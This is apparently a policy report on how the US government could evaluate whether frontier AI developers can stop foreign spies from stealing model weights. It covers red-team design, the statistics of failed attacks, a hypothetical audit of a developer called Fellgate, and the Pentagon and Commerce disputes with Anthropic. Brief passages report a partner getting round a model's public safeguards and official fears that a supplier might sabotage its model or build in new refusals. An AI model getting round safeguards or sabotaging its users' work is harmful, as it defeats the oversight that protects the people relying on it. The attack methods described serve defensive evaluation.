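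Finding assessors should be easier than it was for CMMC. The department turned to private firms for CMMC because it has about 200,000 contractors, too many to inspect itself. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the department's own assessment centre could plausibly assess them with help from the NSA's specialists. Speed is a bigger worry. CMMC took almost six years to get from the law that ordered it to its first phase, and at that pace an AI extension would arrive in late 2031. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) said in January that the department was unlikely to abandon CMMC, but six months later the department suspended the part that relied on outside assessors.

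### Does a certificate predict resistance to attack?

There is good evidence that companies overstate their own security, but much less that certified companies are hard to break into.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) led the department to create CMMC. Auditors selected 26 of 12,075 contractors and examined the security controls at nine of them. According to GAO, they found that contractors didn't consistently follow the rules they had agreed to. The sample wasn't random, so it can't show how many other contractors had similar problems. By 2023, the office had published five audits on contractors' uneven compliance.

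An audit of ten companies and universities that did military research found that four didn't enforce multifactor login or strong passwords and three were slow to find and fix vulnerabilities, MeriTalk reported. RAND puts multifactor login at SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs. An outside inspection that led a company to fix these failures would almost certainly make it harder to attack. The Cyber AB said that, in its own experience, multifactor login was the most useful control, followed by restricted access, monitoring and prompt updates, and that much of the required paperwork added little.

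None of these audits compared break-ins at certified and uncertified companies. GAO's 2026 review graded the department's planning for CMMC rather than the program's effect on security. About 2,000 contractors have earned Level 2 certificates from outside assessors since early 2025, but simply counting their later breaches would be misleading. The first companies to seek a certificate may already have been the most careful, and companies with good monitoring discover more of their breaches.

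The department could run a better comparison with data it already collects. The NSA offers contractors free automated penetration tests, in which software imitates a hacker inside the company's network, and more than 500 participants were using them in August 2025. The department could match the test results with contractors' CMMC scores, which it also holds, to see whether companies with higher scores stop more of the same attacks. The participants are volunteers, so the result might not apply to every contractor, but it would be much better evidence than the department has now.

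Davies told a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security," according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). She objected that a certificate describes a single moment, while attackers and networks keep changing. Her criticism applies even more to self-assessments, which have no independent check. A certificate would be useful evidence that a frontier developer has basic competence, and the lack of one would be a warning. But it would be little evidence that the developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service, because the audits and the 110 requirements both concern much simpler attacks.

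### Clearances, foreign ownership and spies

A facility clearance allows a company to handle classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency grants it after checking the company's ownership, management and security arrangements. Senior managers also need personal clearances. A company can get a facility clearance only if a government agency or cleared contractor needs it for classified work and sponsors it, so a developer that does no such work isn't eligible.

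During the process, the company must disclose foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. If investigators conclude that a foreign interest could influence the company's decisions or gain access to classified information, the government can require safeguards. A board resolution may be enough for a small foreign stake. If foreigners control the company, it may need a proxy agreement, under which cleared American citizens vote the foreign owner's shares and run the business largely without the owner's involvement. The fiscal 2026 defence law's ban on certain foreign AI uses the same idea, since it covers companies under "unmitigated" influence from adversary countries, according to Freshfields.

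Frontier developers raise enormous sums, partly from foreign investors, so an ownership review could reveal a real problem. An investor with a small stake and no special rights is unlikely to see anything secret, but it might if it also rents data centres to the developer or can demand technical briefings.

But a clearance covers only the people and places that handle classified work. A developer can have a cleared office for its defence projects and still keep its weights on an ordinary commercial network. The department may soon change the requirements for AI companies. In October 2026 Emil Michael ordered a study of how commercial providers get onto classified networks, including the rules for their facilities and a possible common security authorisation, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

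A counterintelligence review would look for signs that a foreign service already has a way in, including through a recruited employee who hasn't done anything yet, whom no technical test can find. Reviewers could check employees and suppliers against classified files, ask staff about suspicious approaches, and look for patterns in past incidents. ClearanceJobs, a website about jobs that require security clearances, noted that Congress's proposed AI Security Playbook listed clearance decisions and counterintelligence alongside the protection of model weights.

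Mass screening can flag far more innocent people than spies, however, because very few employees are spies. Suppose two of a developer's 1,000 employees work for a foreign service, and a screening method flags 80% of spies and 2% of everyone else. It would flag about 22 people, of whom 20 would be innocent. A flag should therefore lead to a discreet investigation, not dismissal. Flagging people mainly for their nationality or family ties would also drive away researchers the developer needs, and could miss an American selling secrets for money.

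### Designing a red-team exercise

In a red-team exercise, authorised attackers try to reach a goal such as copying the weights, and the evaluator records how far they get. British banks have had such tests since 2014 under a Bank of England scheme called CBEST, in which testers imitate the groups that intelligence suggests would attack the bank being tested.

The evaluator first agrees on written rules with a few of the developer's senior managers. The rules list the systems, people and buildings the testers may attack, the methods they may use, and who can stop the test. The developer's defenders shouldn't know the dates, since the test also measures whether they notice the attack. The testers can try to steal a decoy instead of the real model weights. The developer puts a file of random numbers, the same size as the weights, behind the same protections, so even a successful attack gives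 the testers nothing valuable.

If the team always starts from the internet and never gets in, the evaluator learns nothing about the defences inside. A foreign service could skip that first step by paying an employee or using an unknown software flaw, so the evaluator should also run tests in which the team starts with an employee's laptop or a cleaner's badge. These head starts let an ordinary team imitate part of an operation that would cost a state millions of dollars.

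The evaluator should record every attempt, including the failures. A report that described only the successful attacks would help the developer fix weaknesses, but nobody could use it to estimate how often an attack would work.

### What ten failed attacks show

Suppose that a red team makes ten independent attacks and all of them fail. If each attack has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result makes this equal to 5%:

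(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

An evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that a similar attack has at most about a 26% chance of success. The true chance could be far lower, but the test can't show it. With more attacks, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of failed attacks. The last column of the table shows what the limit would mean if an adversary tried 20 times.

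| Attacks, all failed | 95% upper limit on one attack's chance of success | Chance that at least one of 20 attacks succeeds, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |

The last column matters because RAND estimates that leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, although they wouldn't aim them all at one company. A developer that stopped 59 attacks in a row could still be likely to lose its weights to an enemy that kept attacking.

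Ten attacks by the same team are rarely independent, because its members tend to use the same tools and fail for the same reasons. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction treats the ten as fewer than two independent attacks, and the upper limit rises to about 81%. An evaluator learns more from several teams with different specialities than from repeated attacks by one team.

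Splitting an attack into stages also helps. A thief might have to get into the office network, move from there to the research servers, and then copy the file. If testers try each stage ten times and always fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the whole attack succeeds is about 4%, compared with 9.5% if they try the whole attack 30 times and always fail. (The limit for each stage is 34% after adjusting for there being three stages, and 0.34³ ≈ 0.04.) But this works only if the testers start each stage with everything a real attacker would have by then, such as passwords stolen in earlier stages.

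AI agents have made large samples of test attacks affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's simulated network cost $168, and at that price 299 attacks would cost about $50,000. But many runs of one model may all miss the same weaknesses, and human defenders would have trouble responding realistically to hundreds of intrusions. Agents are best used to search the network repeatedly, which leaves human testers free to look for weaknesses involving employees, buildings and suppliers.

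However many times a test team fails to break in, its failures don't show whether the developer could stop a stronger attacker. The 26% limit applies only to attacks like the ones the team made, with the same skill, tools and time. A team of 12 could fail 1,000 times against a defence that a foreign service would defeat on its first attempt by using a flaw nobody else knew about.

An evaluator learns more from a successful attack than from a failed one. If one of ten attempts succeeds, the range for the true success rate is still very wide, with an upper limit of 39%, but the success proves that a route exists and shows the developer what to fix. After the fix, the old results are partly out of date because the system has changed.

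### Watching between inspections

With continuous monitoring, the department could see when a developer's defences change. Software could report new copies of the weights, accounts that gain access, missing updates and unusual transfers. Davies wants contractors' checks to become continuous. But a developer has good reason to object to sending the government a live feed from its network, because anyone who broke into the feed would learn how the network is defended. The developer could instead keep the detailed data and send the department only an alert when it broke an agreed rule.

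Incident reports are the only evidence about real attackers, but they leave out the intrusions a company misses. Red-team results can help estimate the number missed. Suppose defenders notice six of ten test intrusions and report three real ones in the same year. If they notice real intrusions at the same rate, the best estimate is 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 real intrusions, two of which they missed. Foreign intelligence services are probably better at hiding than the testers, so the real number could be higher.

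### One evaluation from start to finish

Fellgate is a hypothetical developer with 900 employees and a defense contract that allows the department to test its security. Its unreleased model, F5, is unusually good at hacking, and the model's weights take up two terabytes. Fellgate believes it has reached SL3.

The evaluators cover F5's weights and the methods Fellgate used to train it, wherever they are, so they also examine the research servers, backups, rented machines, offices and the cloud host's maintenance staff. They leave F5's behaviour to the people who test models. They leave distillation to a separate review because F5 has no customers yet.

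**Threat level.** The Governing Council thinks a theft of F5 would put China months ahead in hacking, so it wants protection against OC4, a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency. Such an operation can use 100 specialists for a year, or 5,200 weeks of work. The evaluators have 12 testers for ten weeks, or 120 weeks of work. They can imitate a criminal syndicate (OC3) fairly well, but they need head starts to imitate even parts of an OC4 operation. At $10,000 per tester per week, the team costs $1.2 million, about ten times the department's estimate for the most expensive CMMC assessment.

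**Evidence.** Fellgate gives the evaluators a list of all copies of F5, the names of everyone who can access them, 90 days of access logs, records of export approvals, and lists of its suppliers, investors, and past incidents. The evaluators don't ask for the weights or a description of the training methods, since they can test the protections without either.

The developer sets up decoy files for the testers to steal. Managers also tell 40 researchers about a made-up training method and mark it as restricted, so that testers can try to get the researchers to reveal it in conversation.

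| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Search all storage for copies of F5 | 17 copies found, but Fellgate had listed 14 |
| Ten attacks from the internet | None got into the internal network |
| Ten attacks from an engineer's laptop | Two reached a decoy; defenders noticed six of the ten attacks |
| Six attempts by an authorised researcher to copy a decoy | Two-person approval stopped five; the sixth succeeded through an unlisted backup |
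| One gigabyte a day hidden in outgoing traffic for 20 days | No alert |
| Testers pose as recruiters and approach 12 of the briefed researchers | Three described the made-up method |

The counterintelligence reviewers tell Fellgate only that one supplier needs a closer look. They keep the reason classified.

The evaluators grade Fellgate by its least protected route for each class of attacker, because it did well in some of these tests and an average score would hide the forgotten backup. They give it a provisional SL2 and fail it at SL3, because an insider could have stolen the weights. For SL4 they write "not shown" and list the routes they couldn't test, such as tampered chips and two recruited employees working together.

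The report also includes the numbers. All ten attacks from the internet failed, which puts an upper limit of 26% on their success rate. Attacks from the laptop succeeded 20% of the time, but with only ten attempts, the true rate could be as high as 51%. Stealing a copy of F5 compressed 16-fold would take 125 days at the speed of the undetected leak.

Fellgate must delete the three unlisted copies within 48 hours, close the routes from the laptop within 30 days, and install a limit on outgoing data within 60 days. Until then, it may not make new copies of F5 or move the model to rented servers. It also trains researchers to recognise recruiters who are fishing for information, though the evaluators doubt this will stop a skilled one.

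Two months later, a different team re-tests Fellgate with 20 attacks from a laptop, and all of them fail. The upper limit on the attacks' success rate falls to 14%. The team also repeats the insider and data-leak attempts, and both fail. The evaluators now grade Fellgate at SL3 for computer intrusion and insiders, but note that its methods are still easy to learn through conversation. The grade expires after a year or any major change, such as a new data centre, cloud host or owner, or a much more capable model.

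In the seventh month, Fellgate moves F5 to a data centre that another company runs. The grade lapses for that site, whereas a three-year certificate would have remained valid. The evaluators test only what has changed and find that the host's technicians can read a server's memory while the model is running. Fellgate moves F5 back to its own building until the host can provide chips that keep the weights encrypted in use.

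### Protecting the evaluation file

By the end of the evaluation, the department would have a file listing every copy of F5, the people who could reach it, the attacks that worked and the weaknesses that Fellgate hadn't fixed yet. That file would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service planning to steal the model, and the service might find the evaluators easier to break into than the developer.

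CMMC collects assessment results in central government databases, which makes sense for comparing thousands of contractors. But a single database of every frontier developer's weaknesses would be more useful to a spy than any one company's file, and the US government has lost sensitive files before. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken the background-investigation records of 21.5 million people, including the personal details that applicants for security clearances had provided.

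The evaluators could keep the raw evidence on the developer's premises, on computers with no network connection, and give the department only the grade, the scope, the expiry date and a list of overdue repairs. Each tester would see only the parts they needed for their work. After a re-test confirmed a repair, the team would destroy the attack code and detailed notes. Any remaining evidence would need at least the same protection as the weights, and the testers would need the same vetting as the employees who handle the weights.

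This secrecy makes the evaluators harder to check. If they destroy their notes, a second team can't tell whether they were careless or too friendly with the company, and Congress can't compare how they treated different developers. One compromise is to leave a sealed copy of the notes with the developer and give the department a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. An auditor could later open the copy on site and use the fingerprint to confirm that it hadn't been changed.

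Even the grade is sensitive until the weakness is fixed. If intelligence services learned that Fellgate had failed at SL3, they would know it was a good time to attack, so the department should not publish a failing grade until the developer has had a fair chance to fix the weakness. But if the department could delay publication indefinitely, Fellgate would have less reason to fix it quickly.

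## What powers does the government have over a developer, and who should evaluate it?

Fellgate's contract let the department attack its network. A real developer could refuse such a clause or choose not to sell to the department, and officials would then need another way to get access. In 2026, officials used or threatened to use several strong powers against frontier developers, though Congress had written most of those powers for other purposes. That history also affects who should do the testing, because a company will hesitate to show its weaknesses to an office that might use them against it.

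### Six powers, from mild to strong

| Power | Legal basis | Whom it reaches | Use on AI developers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary partnership | None needed; NSPM-11 encourages it | Any developer that agrees | CAISI's testing agreements; the NSA's examination of unreleased models |
| Contract terms | Procurement law, including section 1513 | Companies that supply the department | "Any lawful use" clause, from January 2026 |
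| Supply-chain-risk designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252; Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Suppliers, and contractors that use their products in defence work | Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Anyone who gives foreigners access to a controlled item | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Defense Production Act | The 1950 act, which Congress renews periodically | Almost any American company | Reporting rule, 2023 to 2025; threat against Anthropic, February 2026 |
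| Classification | Executive order on classified information; Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Information the government owns or controls; patent applications | No public case involving a frontier model |

The department can change contract terms quickly. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He could probably add a right to test security in a similar way, without waiting for the rules under section 1513. But a supplier can negotiate or turn down the contract. The 2025 agreements were worth at most $200 million each, a modest sum for companies that spend that much training a single model.

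The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. It also lets officials demand information and inspect records and premises for purposes connected with the act. Of the powers in the table, it comes closest to letting testers into a developer that sells nothing to the department. President Biden's order of October 2023, since rescinded, relied on the act to make developers report how they protected the weights of their largest models, but it did not require a test of those defences. No court has ruled that the act lets the government require a red-team exercise.

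Classification would be the most drastic step, since only people with clearances could then work on the material and disclosing it could be a crime. But officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce for it. That includes the results of the government's own tests, but not normally weights that a company trained with its own money. The Invention Secrecy Act applies to private inventions, but only those in patent applications, and developers mostly keep their methods as trade secrets.

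It is unclear how far the government's powers extend over code-breaking mathematics. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to keep their December 2026 findings secret, so officials did not have to test those powers.

### How the Pentagon came to blacklist Anthropic

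American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months vetting the company before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

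In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all such limits before Claude could join GenAI.mil, the department's platform for its own staff. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. If he refused, the department would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without its usage limits. The department was threatening to treat the same company as either dangerous or indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

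The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The written justification is a four-page memo by Emil Michael, dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March, and the next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

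Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Evidence in the case contradicted this. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and it can't alter a model or shut it off once the model is on the department's systems. The government then argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version.

That worry is harder to dismiss, because a buyer can't tell from a neural network's weights how it will behave, and new versions arrive every few months. The government's lawyer told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier that reserves control over lawful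 military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

But buying from someone else was an easier remedy, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two separate statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

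| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| What it covers | Contracts for national security systems | Information technology in the department's procurement more broadly |
| First ruling | March: judge blocks the designation | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
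| Latest known step | Permanent injunction | Anthropic seeks a rehearing on 13 October; government opposes it on 18 November |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and that it had given the company no notice or hearing before acting. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic was one. She also found that no law let Hegseth make contractors boycott Anthropic in their unrelated business. Under her order, the department can still stop buying Claude, but it can't use this designation to do so.

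The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions but were applying a different law, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The 2018 act refers to the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product, and the majority held that it does not require bad motives. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build in more refusals, since the company admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether the act's definition fit the company.

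As a result, the department can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work. Other federal agencies can still buy it, and contractors can use it in their commercial business, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted in March. The stakes for Anthropic are still large. The company told Judge Lin that reinstating all the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and the government didn't rebut that evidence.

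The full appeals court may still rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials urged it to do so, objecting that Hegseth announced his decision before collecting reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported the government's reply that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need a rehearing.

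If the Washington ruling stands, the department may have gained a way to press suppliers about security, although the dispute with Anthropic was not about whether a foreign spy could steal Claude's weights. A developer whose defences were so poor that an intruder could tamper with its model would fit the "any person" definition better than Anthropic did. Theft fits less well, because it leaves the original model working as before. Threatening to exclude a supplier is also a crude way to get security flaws fixed, and if the threat fails, the department will have less contact with the company.

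### Eighteen days of export controls

In early June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use. The government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

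In a letter to Amodei on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use them. Export law also counts showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

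Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the use of such a letter for AI models, and for access to them, unprecedented. The government didn't publish the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

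Anthropic's technical staff were at the Commerce Department the following Monday. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June he lifted the controls altogether. In return, according to Frenkel and Swanson, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, Anthropic agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and address them
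- work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models
- report malicious activity

Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. He wrote on X that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, the president's order on frontier models had ruled out compulsory licensing.

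This got a developer to negotiate faster than anything else the government has tried. Anthropic made commitments about future models within three weeks, even though it was suing the Pentagon at the time. The Commerce Department could in principle make a security test a condition of a licence. It would have no power over a company that gave only its American staff access to a model, though few developers could work that way for long.

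The government could act quickly because it had to follow almost no procedure. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, so Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on constitutional arguments. It complied and negotiated. Customers around the world lost access to both models because of a flaw whose seriousness the two sides disputed, and neither side has explained what technical changes resolved the dispute.

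In the same month, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of trusted partners. It warned that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default." The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but disliked the government choosing his customers. Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law, according to the press release *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (EIN Presswire, 2026).

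### The NSA's requests

The third episode involved no published order. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the administration and the developers had been discussing the code-breaking research privately since the summer. The companies had told the NSA and CAISI how fast they were progressing. The administration asked the companies to pause, but he couldn't establish whether all of them did.

He also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. He named neither his sources nor the models, and some of the cases may already be public, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. But his account fits earlier reporting. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was developing secret safety measures with companies, and that lawmakers had complained that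 its approach was "ad-hoc".

VandeHei didn't identify any legal power behind the request to pause, and there may be none. The request could still have been hard to refuse, because the NSA belongs to the department that blacklisted Anthropic, and the administration had already shown that it could take a model off the market overnight. The companies may also have agreed because they thought the request was sensible, since they had raised the alarm themselves.

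VandeHei thought the government had handled the problem well. The secret held for months, and officials warned the public before anyone is known to have broken a widely used cipher. The delays to other models are much harder to judge, because outsiders don't know which models the NSA held up or why. They can't tell whether it applied one standard to all companies, or whether a delay had more to do with politics than with risk.

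### What developers have agreed to

In September 2026, leading companies signed an accord on AI with the White House. On 3 December, officials met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
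| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

These promises concern how models behave, and none of the four milestones requires a company to show that it could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its weights. Each company will also choose and presumably pay its own auditor. Still, six competing companies have accepted outside audits by set dates, so they can hardly object in principle to an outsider checking their work.

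Two developers have gone further by letting assessors work inside the company. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like employees have. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations can publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

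State laws also impose some requirements on developers. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover how they secure the weights of unreleased models. But they have to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so they probably wouldn't have to report that a spy had quietly copied a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

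A federal law could change all this. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill that would override only state laws weaker than its own rules and add audits for AI systems that help build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### The case for each evaluator

**The NSA and the department** know how states steal information because the NSA steals it from other countries. Its specialists can imitate a serious attacker better than any private firm, and its analysts may know which developer a foreign service is currently targeting. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with both the skills and the people to test top models by attacking them. This is a very strong argument for having the NSA and the department test whether a developer could stop a routine state operation, because a team that has never seen such an operation has to guess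 what one looks like.

CAISI is a civilian office that doesn't spy or buy weapons. It publishes some of its results in enough detail for others to criticise. A company can give it a model without giving anything to the military. Its experience is in testing models, though, which takes different skills from breaking into the networks that hold them.

**Independent assessors** can publish their findings, which gives customers, investors and legislators information they couldn't get from a classified report. But they can't award contracts or refuse licences. The organisations now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI mostly study what models do and how they work, so they too would need to hire different people to test defences against spies.

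Developers know their own systems best and can test them every day. They would suffer directly from a theft, and they can fix a weakness within hours of finding it. An outside evaluator who visits once a year would almost certainly have missed the microphone OpenAI found in its conference room.

### Conflicts of interest

Every candidate evaluator has a conflict of interest. The Defense Department's is the worst because it could bias the result for or against a supplier. The department wants the newest models quickly, so it has a reason to pass a supplier it depends on. It has also punished a supplier, and a federal judge found that it did so to make a public example of a critic. If Anthropic had failed a departmental security test in January 2026, Michael could have given a much better reason for the designation in his memo, and outsiders could not easily have told whether the failure or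 the quarrel had led to it.

The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it breaks codes and exploits software flaws as well as helping to fix them. It might prefer to keep quiet about a weakness that it could use abroad. A developer might also wonder whether the NSA's testers would use what they learned about its network only for the test.

CAISI is less independent than it appears. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter, so an unfavourable report from CAISI could reach the official who can shut a model down. The department is also supposed to promote American industry. But no court has found that CAISI or the department retaliated against a developer, and CAISI does not need the models for military operations.

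Independent assessors depend on the developer for access. OpenAI, for example, can decline to renew an agreement, so an assessor that wants to keep its access may soften a report without being asked. A developer that evaluates itself has the clearest conflict of interest, especially shortly before it goes public.

### Secrecy and staffing

The main advantage of independent assessors is that they can publish their findings, but publishing is less useful for security than for safety. A report that a model deceives its users can help everyone who reads it, while details of an unfixed security weakness would mostly help thieves. An independent assessor could still publish which standard it used, when it tested, whether it got the access it asked for, and whether the company fixed serious problems on time. The public has so far received none of this information from the NSA's classified evaluations.

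Using too many evaluators would also create a security risk. Six METR staff with employee-like access are six more people a foreign service could recruit or trick, and if one company had five assessors, the service would have five more organisations to break into.

The NSA has by far the most people. Tens of thousands work at its headquarters in Maryland, though most do other work, and those who can imitate a foreign intelligence service are in demand for real operations. CAISI would need more money or borrowed staff to take over the testing. Its annual budget of $10 million would pay for only eight teams of testers like the one at Fellgate, even if it did nothing else.

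### What happens when the evaluator is wrong

Evaluators make mistakes, which matter most when they lead to penalties. Anthropic received no hearing before the Pentagon designated it. In June the department rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider, according to MLex. Even the court that ruled for the company took almost six months to reach a final decision. The export order arrived on a Friday with no chance to reply. A company that disagrees with a private NSA request has no known procedure to follow.

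Independent assessors need less formal procedure because they can't ban anything, though a mistaken report could still lose a company customers. Official evaluators could remove most of the danger by publishing the standard before the test, showing the company their findings, letting it correct errors, and allowing an appeal to someone who hadn't taken part. Exceptions for emergencies are reasonable if someone reviews them soon afterwards. Procedure can also take too long. The department spent 18 months on Anthropic's facility clearance, and a developer may release several new models in that time.

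### Dividing the work

No single candidate passes all four tests, but they have different strengths, so dividing the work among them is attractive. CAISI could sign the agreement with the developer, publish the standard and issue the grade. The NSA could lend CAISI staff to carry out test attacks, and check staff and suppliers against classified files. An independent auditor with cleared staff could examine a sample of the work and publish a short statement on whether CAISI had followed its own rules. The developer would keep testing itself between visits and report its findings.

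The hardest part would be keeping the results from the department's buyers. NSA staff work for the secretary of defense, who could ask for the results during a dispute with a supplier. An internal promise not to look wouldn't reassure many companies after 2026. Congress could forbid officials to use the findings in a contract dispute or a designation, except for evidence that a foreign power had tampered with a model the department uses. Congress would also have to decide what CAISI should do when a developer refuses to take part, since CAISI now has only voluntary agreements.

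Such an arrangement would cover a developer the department had excluded from its contracts. CAISI could test Anthropic now if the company agreed, whatever the appeals court decides about the Pentagon's designation.

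## What would tighter security cost open research and the pace of progress?

Even a trusted evaluator could do harm by requiring too much security. Isolated networks, staff vetting and secret methods make spying harder, but also make it harder to hire people, share results and let outsiders look for faults. Congress told the department to weigh drawbacks like these when it writes the section 1513 rules, but did not say how much weight to give them.

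### What developers already keep secret

The leading developers stopped publishing most of their methods even though the government did not order them to. Of 95 notable AI models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had fully open code, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In 2020, about as many models had fully open code as came without training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or how long they trained them. Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 models and universities working alone produced one, so company policy largely determines what other researchers can learn about the most advanced models.

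A new security rule would therefore block little of what these companies still publish. It would do more damage if it also covered universities and non-profit laboratories. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code, built a model that matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to better selection and cleaning of the data. Chinese developers can use that result, but so can American start-ups that can't afford to train a model as large as Grok 4.

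Secrecy about what models can do would be a bigger change. When AISI published its results for GPT-6 Astra in December, British officials could tell organisations that their older risk assessments were probably out of date. If the results had been classified, most of those organisations would have learned about the danger from an attack. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials must make decisions before they have good evidence about a risk. Classifying test results makes this worse for everyone without a clearance. Some results are exceptions, such as the code-breaking findings, because even the news that a weakness exists helps an attacker.

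### Outside safety researchers

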